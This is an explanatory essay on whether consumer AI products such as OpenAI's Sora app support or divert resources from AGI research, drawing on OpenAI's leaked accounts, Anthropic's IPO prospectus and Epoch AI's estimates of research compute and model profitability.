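# Do consumer AI products advance the path to AGI or divert resources from it?

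## What is the dispute about?

Several of the companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, also offer products to the public, including chatbots, video generators, AI companions and office software. Some critics, including current and former employees of these companies, think the products draw money, chips and talent away from the research. Defenders think the products pay for the research and that the companies learn things from them that they could not learn in a laboratory. The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a social app called Sora.

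### The Sora launch

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025 together with Sora 2, a new model that turns a written description into a short video with sound. The launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), described a scrolling feed of AI-made clips that users could watch, remix and add to. Users could also record their face and voice once and then insert themselves into any scene. The app was free, but it was invitation-only and at first limited to iPhones in the United States and Canada. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* cited outside estimates of about 164,000 downloads in two days, and by that Friday the app topped Apple's list of free apps. OpenAI withdrew it in April 2026.

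Many of them were also appalled. The usual word was "slop", meaning AI content that costs almost nothing to make and has little value. Some of the unease came from inside OpenAI. John Hallman, who works there on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), acknowledged having "felt some concern", as Hayden Field (2025) reported in *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop*. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that he was both worried and excited, and thought it too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of other social apps. Rohan Pandey, who had already left OpenAI, invited people who would rather work on AI for science than on an endless video feed to join him at Periodic Labs, a start-up.

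Hallman and Barak worried about what such a feed might do to its users, but neither argued that it would slow OpenAI's research. Pandey's recruiting pitch came closer to that argument, since a researcher who leaves over a product is a loss to the laboratory, but the pitch isn't evidence that anybody left.

The post that did most to frame the argument came from an X user outside OpenAI, in response to an essay by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Altman had published the essay a week before the launch, calling for a vast expansion of AI data centres. In a passage that the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) reprinted the same day, he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power (an amount of electricity that would supply several million homes), AI might find out how to cure cancer or might tutor every student on earth. Without enough, someone would have to choose between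 the two. The X user contrasted the Altman who needed seven trillion dollars and ten gigawatts to cure cancer with the one now launching "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads". This was not quite fair to Altman, who wrote "maybe" about the cancer cure and named no sum of money in that passage. But the joke was effective because it applied his own premise that computing power is scarce enough to make cancer research compete with tutoring, which means cancer research must compete with videos too.

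Altman answered in early October. Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the reply in full in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a long review of the launch. Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needs capital to build AI that can do science, and that "for sure we are focused on AGI with almost all of our research effort". He also saw some pleasure in giving the public new things to play with along the way, and wrote that OpenAI would "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He added that people had also asked who needed ChatGPT and where the AGI was.

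"Almost all of our research effort" doesn't cover the chips used to make videos for users, or the work the app took from engineers whom OpenAI does not count as researchers. Altman gave no figures for any of these, including the research effort. His comparison with ChatGPT is a better argument. By April 2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT regularly and OpenAI's revenue was running at $24 billion a year, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, so the people who saw no point in it in 2022 had greatly underestimated it. But ChatGPT is a single success that Altman chose in hindsight from his own company's products, so it is little evidence of whether the next product will succeed.

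The Sora team launched the app with hardly any plan for making money. Its only stated intention was to let users pay for extra videos when demand exceeded the available chips. Within days Altman told users that the company would have to earn something from video generation, and Axios, in *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things*, took this to mean subscriptions, advertising or both. The launch announcement also gave another defence, which Altman left out of his reply. The team argued that a model trained on enough video starts to simulate the physical world, and that such systems will be critical for AI that understands that world. On that view, the video model was itself AGI research, and the app was a way for people to have fun with it along the way.

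Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had launched a similar product, Vibes, the week before Sora. *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presented it as a feed of short AI-generated videos in Meta's AI app that would become more personal to each user over time. Vibes first ran on models from two outside firms, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, while Meta continued developing its own. The dispute also covers OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT and companion chatbots that play a friend or a lover. It extends to tools for office work and programming, which both businesses and individuals buy and which hardly anyone calls slop. Critics of these tools ask whether a laboratory that spends its time improving spreadsheets is still working on general intelligence.

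### Chips, training and inference

The laboratories do not agree on what AGI is, and some avoid the term. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The difference in definitions matters a little for the dispute, because the same product can seem useful for reaching one goal but a diversion from another. A video generator, for example, is more obviously useful for building an AGI that must move around in the physical world than for building one that must be very good at mathematics.

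A frontier laboratory is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. These laboratories need compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips, which people measure in arithmetic operations, hours of chip use or money.

AI companies use chips for both training and inference. In training, a lab runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or generate a video. Training a given model ends at some point, whereas the cost of inference grows with every user and request. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) asked for more inference compute to run the models and more training compute "to keep making them better and better".

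Compute can be divided into research compute, which is used to develop models by any means, and the compute that serves customers. This division is more useful here than the one between training and inference, which only loosely matches research and products. Researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate data for the next ones, and a company may train a model mainly to sell it. Chips can switch between research and serving customers, so a popular app can take chips away from research, but it can also help research by paying for more of them.

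### A test for whether a product helps

So when does a consumer product advance AGI research? It does if the money, data and techniques it brings to the research are worth more than the compute and staff time it takes away, compared with what the laboratory would otherwise have done. The difference is the product's net effect:

net effect = (money + data + techniques gained) − (compute + staff time taken)

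Each term is the difference between what research receives with the product and what it would have received if the laboratory had never launched it. Revenue spent on advertising the app doesn't count because it does nothing to advance AGI.

The last part of the definition matters most. Imagine an app that earns $300 million a year and ties up chips worth $400 million (both numbers are invented). A critic would call its $100 million loss a drain, but the app's accounts would show the same loss in two very different cases. In the first, the app's popularity persuades investors to put in a billion dollars that they would otherwise have kept, and half of that goes to research. After covering the app's loss, research is $400 million better off. In the second, there are no such investors, and without the app the laboratory would have used the same chips for a coding tool earning $700 million. The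 tool would have made a $300 million profit, so choosing the app leaves the laboratory $400 million worse off.

People outside a laboratory cannot see what would have happened without the product, and people inside can only guess. The gains and losses to research also have no common unit. A technique that the video team develops and the language team borrows a year later has no price, and neither does a month of a gifted researcher's attention. The app also uses chips today, while the data centre that its revenue might help build opens years from now, so the same product could slow research at first and speed it up later.

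Even the simpler task of counting what a product uses is difficult, because laboratories do not fully separate research from products. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting from March 2026, cites current and former OpenAI employees who said that managers often moved compute between teams at short notice. It also reports that the Sora team belonged to the research department, although its job was to ship one of the company's best-known products. At least some of the work on Sora could therefore presumably count as "research effort" in Altman's sense. OpenAI's launch credits for Sora listed 26 people under research and 47 under product, with one person on both lists.

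The dispute also depends on what counts as "the product". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the Sora 2 model was excellent but the social network around it was a bad idea. The two are separate decisions with separate costs. OpenAI could have trained the model and sold access to it without building a feed, and its researchers would have learned the same things from the model without the expense of the feed. Defending Sora as research into simulating the world therefore helps justify the model but does little to justify the app. Meta, by contrast, at first used other firms' models for its Vibes feed, so it can't have learned much about training one from the feed, though the feed presumably also took less of its researchers' time.

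### Three different complaints

Critics of these products often make several complaints at once. The cancer post, for example, can be read as a point about scarce chips or as a charge of hypocrisy. It helps to separate the complaints, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

One complaint is that products slow AGI down, which is the causal claim that the net-effect test addresses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, raised a version of it when he asked why OpenAI would spend "staff time and intellectual energy" on the app if it expected AGI within the current US presidency. His question also implies that the launch reveals how near OpenAI really believes AGI is. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, likewise found it telling that the company released such an app at all. They may be right, but this is an inference about the company's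 expectations, and a company that privately thinks AGI is twenty years off might sensibly build a profitable app first. Not everyone who complains of distraction has AGI in mind. When Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, warned staff in March 2026 against "side quests", she wanted them to concentrate on productivity tools, above all for businesses.

Another complaint is that the products betray a charitable mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the stated aim of building AGI that benefits all of humanity, and Platformer reported that many commentators asked what a slop feed had to do with that. Elon Musk, one of the founders, made a broader form of the charge in a 2024 lawsuit, claiming that Altman had put commercial interests above the public good. OpenAI denied it. The complaint does not depend on whether the products speed up or slow down research, because an app could pay for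 a new data centre and still be something no charity ought to run.

The dispute is also about harm to users and the public. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the nonprofit Public Citizen, citing people's rights to their own likeness and the stability of democracy, demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. The political scientist Jose Marichal told O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, that people need a mostly trustworthy information environment to govern themselves. OpenAI shared some of these fears, as that headline suggests. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman promised that OpenAI would discontinue the app if most users did not feel after six months that it had made their lives better and the company could not fix it. He did not mention AGI in that promise. When OpenAI did drop Sora, The Information,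 in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, attributed the decision to a cull of "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, which is a reason of the first kind and unrelated to harm.

The complaints sometimes overlap. A year before Sora, Fortune (2024) reported that constant pressure to launch products was straining OpenAI's research and safety teams, and that many employees thought Altman had released a model called o1 before it was ready. The rushed release burdened researchers and may have endangered the public. But o1 was also a real advance in step-by-step reasoning, so the product and the research were partly the same thing.

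None of this settles whether faster progress towards AGI would be welcome. Mowshowitz thinks it would be highly unwise to build AGI any time soon. Even so, he objects to the Sora feed because of what it does to people. Someone who shares his view of AGI but cares less about feeds could welcome the app, because the chips generating its videos aren't training more powerful models. They would have to change their mind if the app earned more for the research than it took.

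## What do AI laboratories spend their research money on?

In October 2025 Altman wrote that "almost all" of OpenAI's research effort was going into AGI, but at the time nobody outside the company could check even how much it spent on research. The first solid numbers leaked the next summer, when Zitron (2026) published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry's finances, but he added little comment to the figures, and he reports that the *Financial Times* verified them independently. In October 2026 Anthropic had to disclose its own costs because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Research is the largest expense at both companies.

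### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's costs were about $34 billion in 2025, of which $19.18 billion, or 56%, went to research and development (R&D). Its cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, was much lower, at $7.5 billion. At an AI company, most of that cost is inference. The table gives every line for both years, in billions of dollars, along with what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

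| | 2024 | Share of costs | 2025 | Share of costs | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 63% | 19.18 | 56% | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 21% | 7.50 | 22% | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 9% | 5.73 | 17% | 0.53 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 7% | 1.57 | 5% | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | | 34.0 | | 17.2 |

OpenAI's research spending grew two and a half times between the two years but fell as a share of total costs. Sales and marketing spending grew fivefold and took up the share that research lost, while the share spent on serving ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users hardly changed. These figures therefore give more support to the claim that marketing crowds out research at OpenAI than to the claim that serving users does.

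That conclusion depends on where OpenAI records the cost of inference for free users. Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users subscribe, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). A company can treat free use as a cost of delivering its product, or as a way to find customers and record it under sales and marketing. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft include $527 million for sales and marketing, which might be for chips that serve free users, though it might equally be for advertising or something else that Microsoft sells.

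About 62% of the money OpenAI paid Microsoft was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly model training. Another 35% was for cost of revenue. OpenAI paid other people and companies a further $8.59 billion for research. Presumably much of that was for researchers' pay and chips rented from other suppliers, but Zitron's report doesn't break it down.

The Microsoft payments are also the nearest thing in the accounts to a division of OpenAI's chips between research and customers, and they suggest that research got about 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, arrived at a lower number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) relies on reported figures and has OpenAI dividing its compute about evenly in 2025. Research had taken nearer three-quarters the year before. In dollars, though, research compute still grew a good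 deal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's whole cloud bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so even an even split would have raised research compute from about $5 billion to about $8 billion. (The $16.3 billion is a little less than OpenAI paid Microsoft alone, so the reported figures and the accounts do not quite fit together.)

Laboratories are unlikely to welcome research's falling share. Dwarkesh (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that a laboratory spending most of its compute on inference is "kind of declaring that AI progress has stalled", because it would be choosing today's customers over better models. This is his understanding of how the laboratories think, from a post he wrote in two hours, but it fits the plans OpenAI has shown investors. According to Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите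 на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI forecast spending $121 billion on research compute in 2028. That is more than six times its entire research and development budget for 2025.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and programmers, which makes it a useful comparison with a company built around a consumer chatbot. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a prospectus, the document that American regulators require before a company offers shares to the public. The company submitted it on 26 October. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks that sum down by use:

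| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

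The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. If free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cost less than $640 million, the research figure would be higher by the difference. Counting the whole cost of revenue as compute probably also understates research, since some of that money likely went to other things. So at least 66% of the compute went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and at most 27% went to paying customers.

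A year earlier those two shares were 52% and 44%. Anthropic's share of compute for research therefore rose while its revenue grew fourteenfold. One reason is that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Another is that Anthropic, which orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, could not meet customer demand. Tom's Hardware points out that this shortage probably kept the serving bill down. Anthropic could presumably have sold some of the chip time that it kept for research. It runs all its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates them.

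Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the original, added results for the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole of the first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About half, $5 billion, was spent on chips that Anthropic rented at short notice. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the company admits such chips cost "significantly more" than those it orders years ahead. Although Anthropic rents them when demand outruns its capacity, all its chips are in one pool, so nobody can say whether the expensive ones answered customers' questions or trained the next model.

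Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on compute in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The share of compute going to research seems to have held up. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that about 25% of Anthropic's compute served paying customers in November and assigns the rest to research and training. The 25% agrees well with the filing, but assigning all the rest to research and training overstates research's share, because the remainder also includes free users and all use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff.

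Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that auditors have checked Anthropic's annual accounts but not its results for 2026. They also complain that the company doesn't disclose how much work its models do for customers or how much of the capacity it has ordered is in use. Comparisons between years will also get harder, because Anthropic has begun to lease equipment directly instead of buying computing as a service, and accountants treat such leases more like investments.

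Even so, a filing is much better than the press-based estimates that preceded it. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The prospectus lists $12.65 billion in operating expenses for that year, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The earlier estimate was therefore about 7% too low for research compute and inference combined, and nearly a quarter too low overall. Most estimates of what happens inside AI companies still rely on press reports.

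Research's share of compute fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic, but this doesn't establish that a consumer chatbot takes more away from research than a business product does, because the figures cover different years and the companies may record free use differently. As a share of all costs, research compute looks fairly similar at the two companies. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for research were 31% of its costs in 2025, and Anthropic's compute for research and internal use was at least 35% of its costs in the first half of 2026. The companies differ more clearly in marketing. OpenAI spent 44% of its revenue on sales and marketing in 2025. Anthropic spent 19% in the first half of 2026, including fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

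Outsiders cannot break down research spending in even this much detail for Google and Meta, because their laboratories are part of far larger businesses. Epoch AI is not sure how much of the compute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supports Google's ordinary business.

### Inside the research compute

Epoch AI has twice tried to measure how much the final training run that produces a new model costs compared with all the work that prepares for it. It began with OpenAI in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) then extended the method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their research compute bills when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

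The method starts with a company's annual spending on research compute. The Chinese companies report this in their listing documents. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents the company had shown investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "research". OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion.

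A company pays for training some months before it releases a model, so Epoch AI matched each year of spending to the models released about a quarter later. For OpenAI, these included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1 and o3, and Sora Turbo, an early version of its video generator.

Then Epoch AI estimates the cost of each final run. It usually has a rough idea of how many arithmetic operations the training of a model required, and a formula turns operations into money:

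cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The bracket is the number of useful operations that one chip performs in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical top speed that the chip achieves, and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is inside the range that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4o, would need about 22 million chip-hours if each chip had a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and achieved 25% of it. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $45 million. But Denain and Wu allow utilisation to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3, and those two uncertainties alone put the cost anywhere from $24 million to $112 million.

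Denain and Wu assume a lower chip utilisation for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They do so because the model first has to generate the outputs, which uses the chips less fully.

Epoch AI knew more about the chips used to train GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, than about the number of operations, so it calculated the cost from the chips and the training time. It estimated from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle (65,000 chips, 120 days, $2 per chip per hour) give about $375 million. Epoch AI's total for all of OpenAI's final training runs that year is about $500 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it.

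Final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's final runs made up less than 4% of its total spending in 2024 and cost less than half of what it spent on sales and marketing.

Most of the other 90% or so pays for working out what to do in the final training run. Researchers try ideas on small models, then on larger ones to see which still work. They use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text or problems for the next model to learn from. They also train whole models that the company never releases. Some of the chips are used for basic research, which may not lead to a particular model. Epoch AI can't say how much each of these takes, because it calculates only the category's total, by subtraction.

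This estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI's investor documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The estimate also relies on a guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. If it spread them over three, total research compute cost $6 billion and the final runs' share drops to about 8%. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers wait or fix bugs, so the final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending.

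The main finding still seems to hold, however. Even if every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, the training run would have cost about $1.2 billion, only a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute. The leaked accounts are also consistent with the $5 billion estimate for that compute, since they put OpenAI's total research and development spending in 2024 at $7.81 billion, which leaves a plausible amount for salaries.

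### Research for AGI or for the next release

Altman's claim tells outsiders very little, because it is hard to think of a figure in OpenAI's accounts that could prove it wrong. If he had meant the company's whole effort, he would be wrong, because 44% of its costs in 2025 had nothing to do with research. But he wrote "research effort", and people can disagree about which research counts as product work. If only the final runs of released models count, the 2024 figures leave about 90% of research compute for everything else, and "almost all" is about right. A sceptic could also count the experiments and the synthetic data, arguing that they exist mainly to improve the next release. That would leave only basic research, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that is. Altman might also say that GPT-4.5 was a step towards AGI, in which case the final runs would support his claim too.

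Accounting practice supports the sceptic's reading. Basic research looks for knowledge without a particular use in view, whereas product-directed research is meant to create or improve something for sale. American accounting rules put both under research and development, so six months of a team's work on making ChatGPT better at searching the web is reported in the same category as a study of why models generalise. Epoch AI's list of OpenAI's models for 2024 includes product work such as SearchGPT, a search product, and an update that let GPT-4o generate images. Epoch estimates that all such updates together used between 1% and 100% of the compute that originally trained GPT-4o, so even the product work that is publicly visible could have used very little compute or a lot.

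OpenAI seems to draw some distinction of its own. In documents it showed investors, it separated "research" from training and treated the research as something that would stay useful for years. On Epoch AI's two-year guess, this "research" was $2 billion of the $5 billion, or 40%. That may be the closest public figure to a share for basic research, but it is weak because Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI decided what belonged in each category. The $3 billion for training can't simply be counted as product work either, since final runs account for at most about a sixth of it.

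The amount of experimenting a company does may be a poor sign of its ambition. A company merely building products would be expected to copy what works and use its compute for final runs. Both Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were well behind the frontier and could have learned a great deal from the leaders' papers and models. Anthropic even accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. MiniMax does have the highest share for final runs, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think that three companies are too few to settle the matter. If a follower also uses nearly 90% of its research compute outside final runs, then a high share at OpenAI is no evidence that the company is aiming at AGI, because developing models may simply require that much experimenting.

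The pace of releases strengthens the objection. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Investor.bg, OpenAI and Anthropic are both releasing new models faster than ever and spending more to train them. Both companies calculate profit with and without training costs. Excluding those costs makes sense if research is an investment that the company could stop, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that it could cut them. But if customers would leave for a rival as soon as the new models stopped coming, much of this research is an ordinary cost of staying in business. Dwarkesh, by contrast, thinks that the laboratories expect their current models to look very poor within a year and sell them mainly to make the case for training smarter ones.

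These readings conflict less than they appear to, because the model a company needs next year to keep its customers may also be its best attempt yet at general intelligence. The distinction between basic and product-directed research is based on purpose, not on how far the work advances knowledge, and a single training run can serve both purposes. Some work improves a product without making the underlying model more capable, such as designing a feed or finding a cheaper way to run an old model, but the accounts don't identify that work.

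Internal use also makes research spending hard to separate from other spending. Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion for Anthropic includes the company's own use of Claude, which is heavy. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that code runs experiments, so the inference behind it is as much a part of research as a training run, but some presumably runs other systems, such as billing. Anthropic's stated plans suggest that the code for experiments matters a great deal to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a bet on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to the amended filing, AI may "imminently" be speeding up the company's progress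 dramatically, as its own safety policy defines this. If so, a good part of the internal use belongs with research, though the filing doesn't give a figure for it.

Video is the hardest case for anyone who wants to read "research" as "AGI research". Epoch AI counts Sora Turbo among OpenAI's research results for 2024, with a final run somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. At the prices in the GPT-4o example, this is anything from $2 million to more than $200 million. At MiniMax the sums are smaller but the share is large. Its video generator, Hailuo, brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and Denain and Wu estimate that one version, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of all the compute in its final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. So its unusually high figure may come from a commercial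 video product and have nothing to do with catching up. (The 12.2% is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could take Hailuo out of the final runs but not out of the research bill.)

OpenAI's accounts have no separate line for video. The Sora team was part of the research department, so its experiments were probably counted as research and development. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no definition that separates frontier AI from uses such as video generation.

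## Do consumer products pay for research?

Altman defended Sora partly on the grounds that OpenAI needs capital and the app might bring some in. A product can bring in capital in two ways. Customers may pay more for it than it costs to run and sell, leaving a surplus for research. Or its sales and popularity may persuade investors to fund the company. A chatbot that loses money can still attract investment if investors expect its users to become profitable later.

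### OpenAI's surplus in 2025

OpenAI's leaked accounts allow a rough calculation of the surplus. Its revenue in 2025, as Zitron reported, was $13.07 billion. Cost of revenue took $7.5 billion of that and left $5.57 billion, enough to pay 29% of the year's research bill of $19.18 billion. But OpenAI also spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. In billions of dollars:

13.07 − 7.50 − 5.73 = −0.16

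That figure is slightly negative even before administrative costs, so on this reckoning OpenAI's sales paid for none of its research in 2025. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors points out in *OpenAI, adding it up* that about 9% of the revenue came from two of the company's own shareholders rather than ordinary customers. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million.

The 29% is hard to interpret because some of the reported marketing spending may be the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) think so in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI. They cite press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion served paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. OpenAI's total cost of revenue was only $7.5 billion, less than its reported inference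 spending, so it must have recorded some inference elsewhere.

The accounts give this theory some support. An earlier press report put OpenAI's 2024 sales and marketing spending at $300 million, but the audited figure is $1.11 billion. Free inference is a plausible explanation for the difference of about $800 million. The payments to Microsoft are evidence against at least the strongest version of the theory. Microsoft received only $527 million for sales and marketing in 2025, so if the whole $4 billion is in that line, OpenAI must have served most of its free users on other companies' chips.

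If the marketing line includes the full $4 billion cost of serving free users, the $5.57 billion is what was left from paying customers before that cost. Subtracting it leaves $1.57 billion, or 8% of the research bill, and only about $1.7 billion of the marketing line is marketing in the usual sense. If the cost of serving free users is all in cost of revenue, the 29% figure stands, and OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on advertising, salespeople and the like. It could cut a good part of that and still have a chatbot. In both cases, −$0.16 billion remains after subtracting the whole marketing line.

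Without free users, OpenAI would have had a surplus of about $3.8 billion, equal to a fifth of its research spending. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) cites a report that by October 2025 OpenAI kept 70% of its revenue after the cost of running models for paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024. But OpenAI couldn't drop the free version and keep the $3.8 billion, because many subscribers presumably tried it first.

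Both revenue and losses have grown a great deal since. According to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company has not itemized its costs for that quarter, so the surplus could be positive by now, but it would still fall far short of covering the research.

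### Anthropic's surplus in 2026

The same calculation for Anthropic's first half of 2026 comes out very differently. Tom's Hardware gives revenue of $16.29 billion, against $2.38 billion for serving customers. Sales and marketing cost another $3.17 billion:

16.29 − 2.38 − 3.17 = 10.74

Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for research and administration. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that it still made an operating loss of $693 million, so those expenses must have come to about $11.4 billion. The money it kept from sales covered 94% of them.

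The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because the companies record sales through cloud providers differently. When Amazon or Google resells Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the reseller's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain such sales, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. The difference mostly disappears from the calculation above, because Anthropic records the resellers' fees under sales and marketing, where they make up most of the total.

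Anthropic is therefore good evidence that selling AI can pay for frontier research, but poor evidence about consumer products, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* puts their share at more than 80%. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*, $13.1 billion of the half-year's revenue came from fees for metered use, paid mostly by businesses, and the rest came from subscriptions. Some of the subscribers are businesses too. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, customers who had each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of the revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

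The surplus is also recent and may not be stable. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 2 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so investors were paying for nearly all of its research. The company made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and then a loss of $567 million in the third, though Sacra notes that third-quarter costs included about $2 billion for matching donations, which are unrelated to selling Claude.

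### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

Altman and Amodei have both argued that a model earns enough to cover its own development costs, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's revenue from those four months, including revenue from older models. The table shows their estimates, which they revised in March 2026.

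| GPT-5's four months | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference, for paying and free users | 4 |
| Staff, apart from research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' inference | 0.5 |
| Offices, lawyers and administration | 0.2 |

OpenAI had about $2 billion of revenue left after paying for inference. After the other costs, it roughly broke even, with a margin plausibly between −30% and 10%. These figures exclude the roughly one-fifth of its revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft under a deal, which probably pushed it into a loss.

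None of that includes developing GPT-5, and there is no clear way to decide which research to count, such as whether to include failed experiments or work on earlier reasoning models. Sevilla and colleagues used a simple and rather lenient rule, counting only the four months between the release of the previous reasoning model, o3, and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in that time, so GPT-5's $2 billion repaid about 40% of it. At that pace, repaying the rest would have taken another six months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 before then, within three months of GPT-5's release.

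The accounts leaked in June suggest the shortfall was larger. Sevilla and colleagues assumed $15 billion of research spending for 2025, but the audited figure is $19.18 billion. At that rate, an average four months of research cost $6.4 billion, and $2 billion is less than a third of that.

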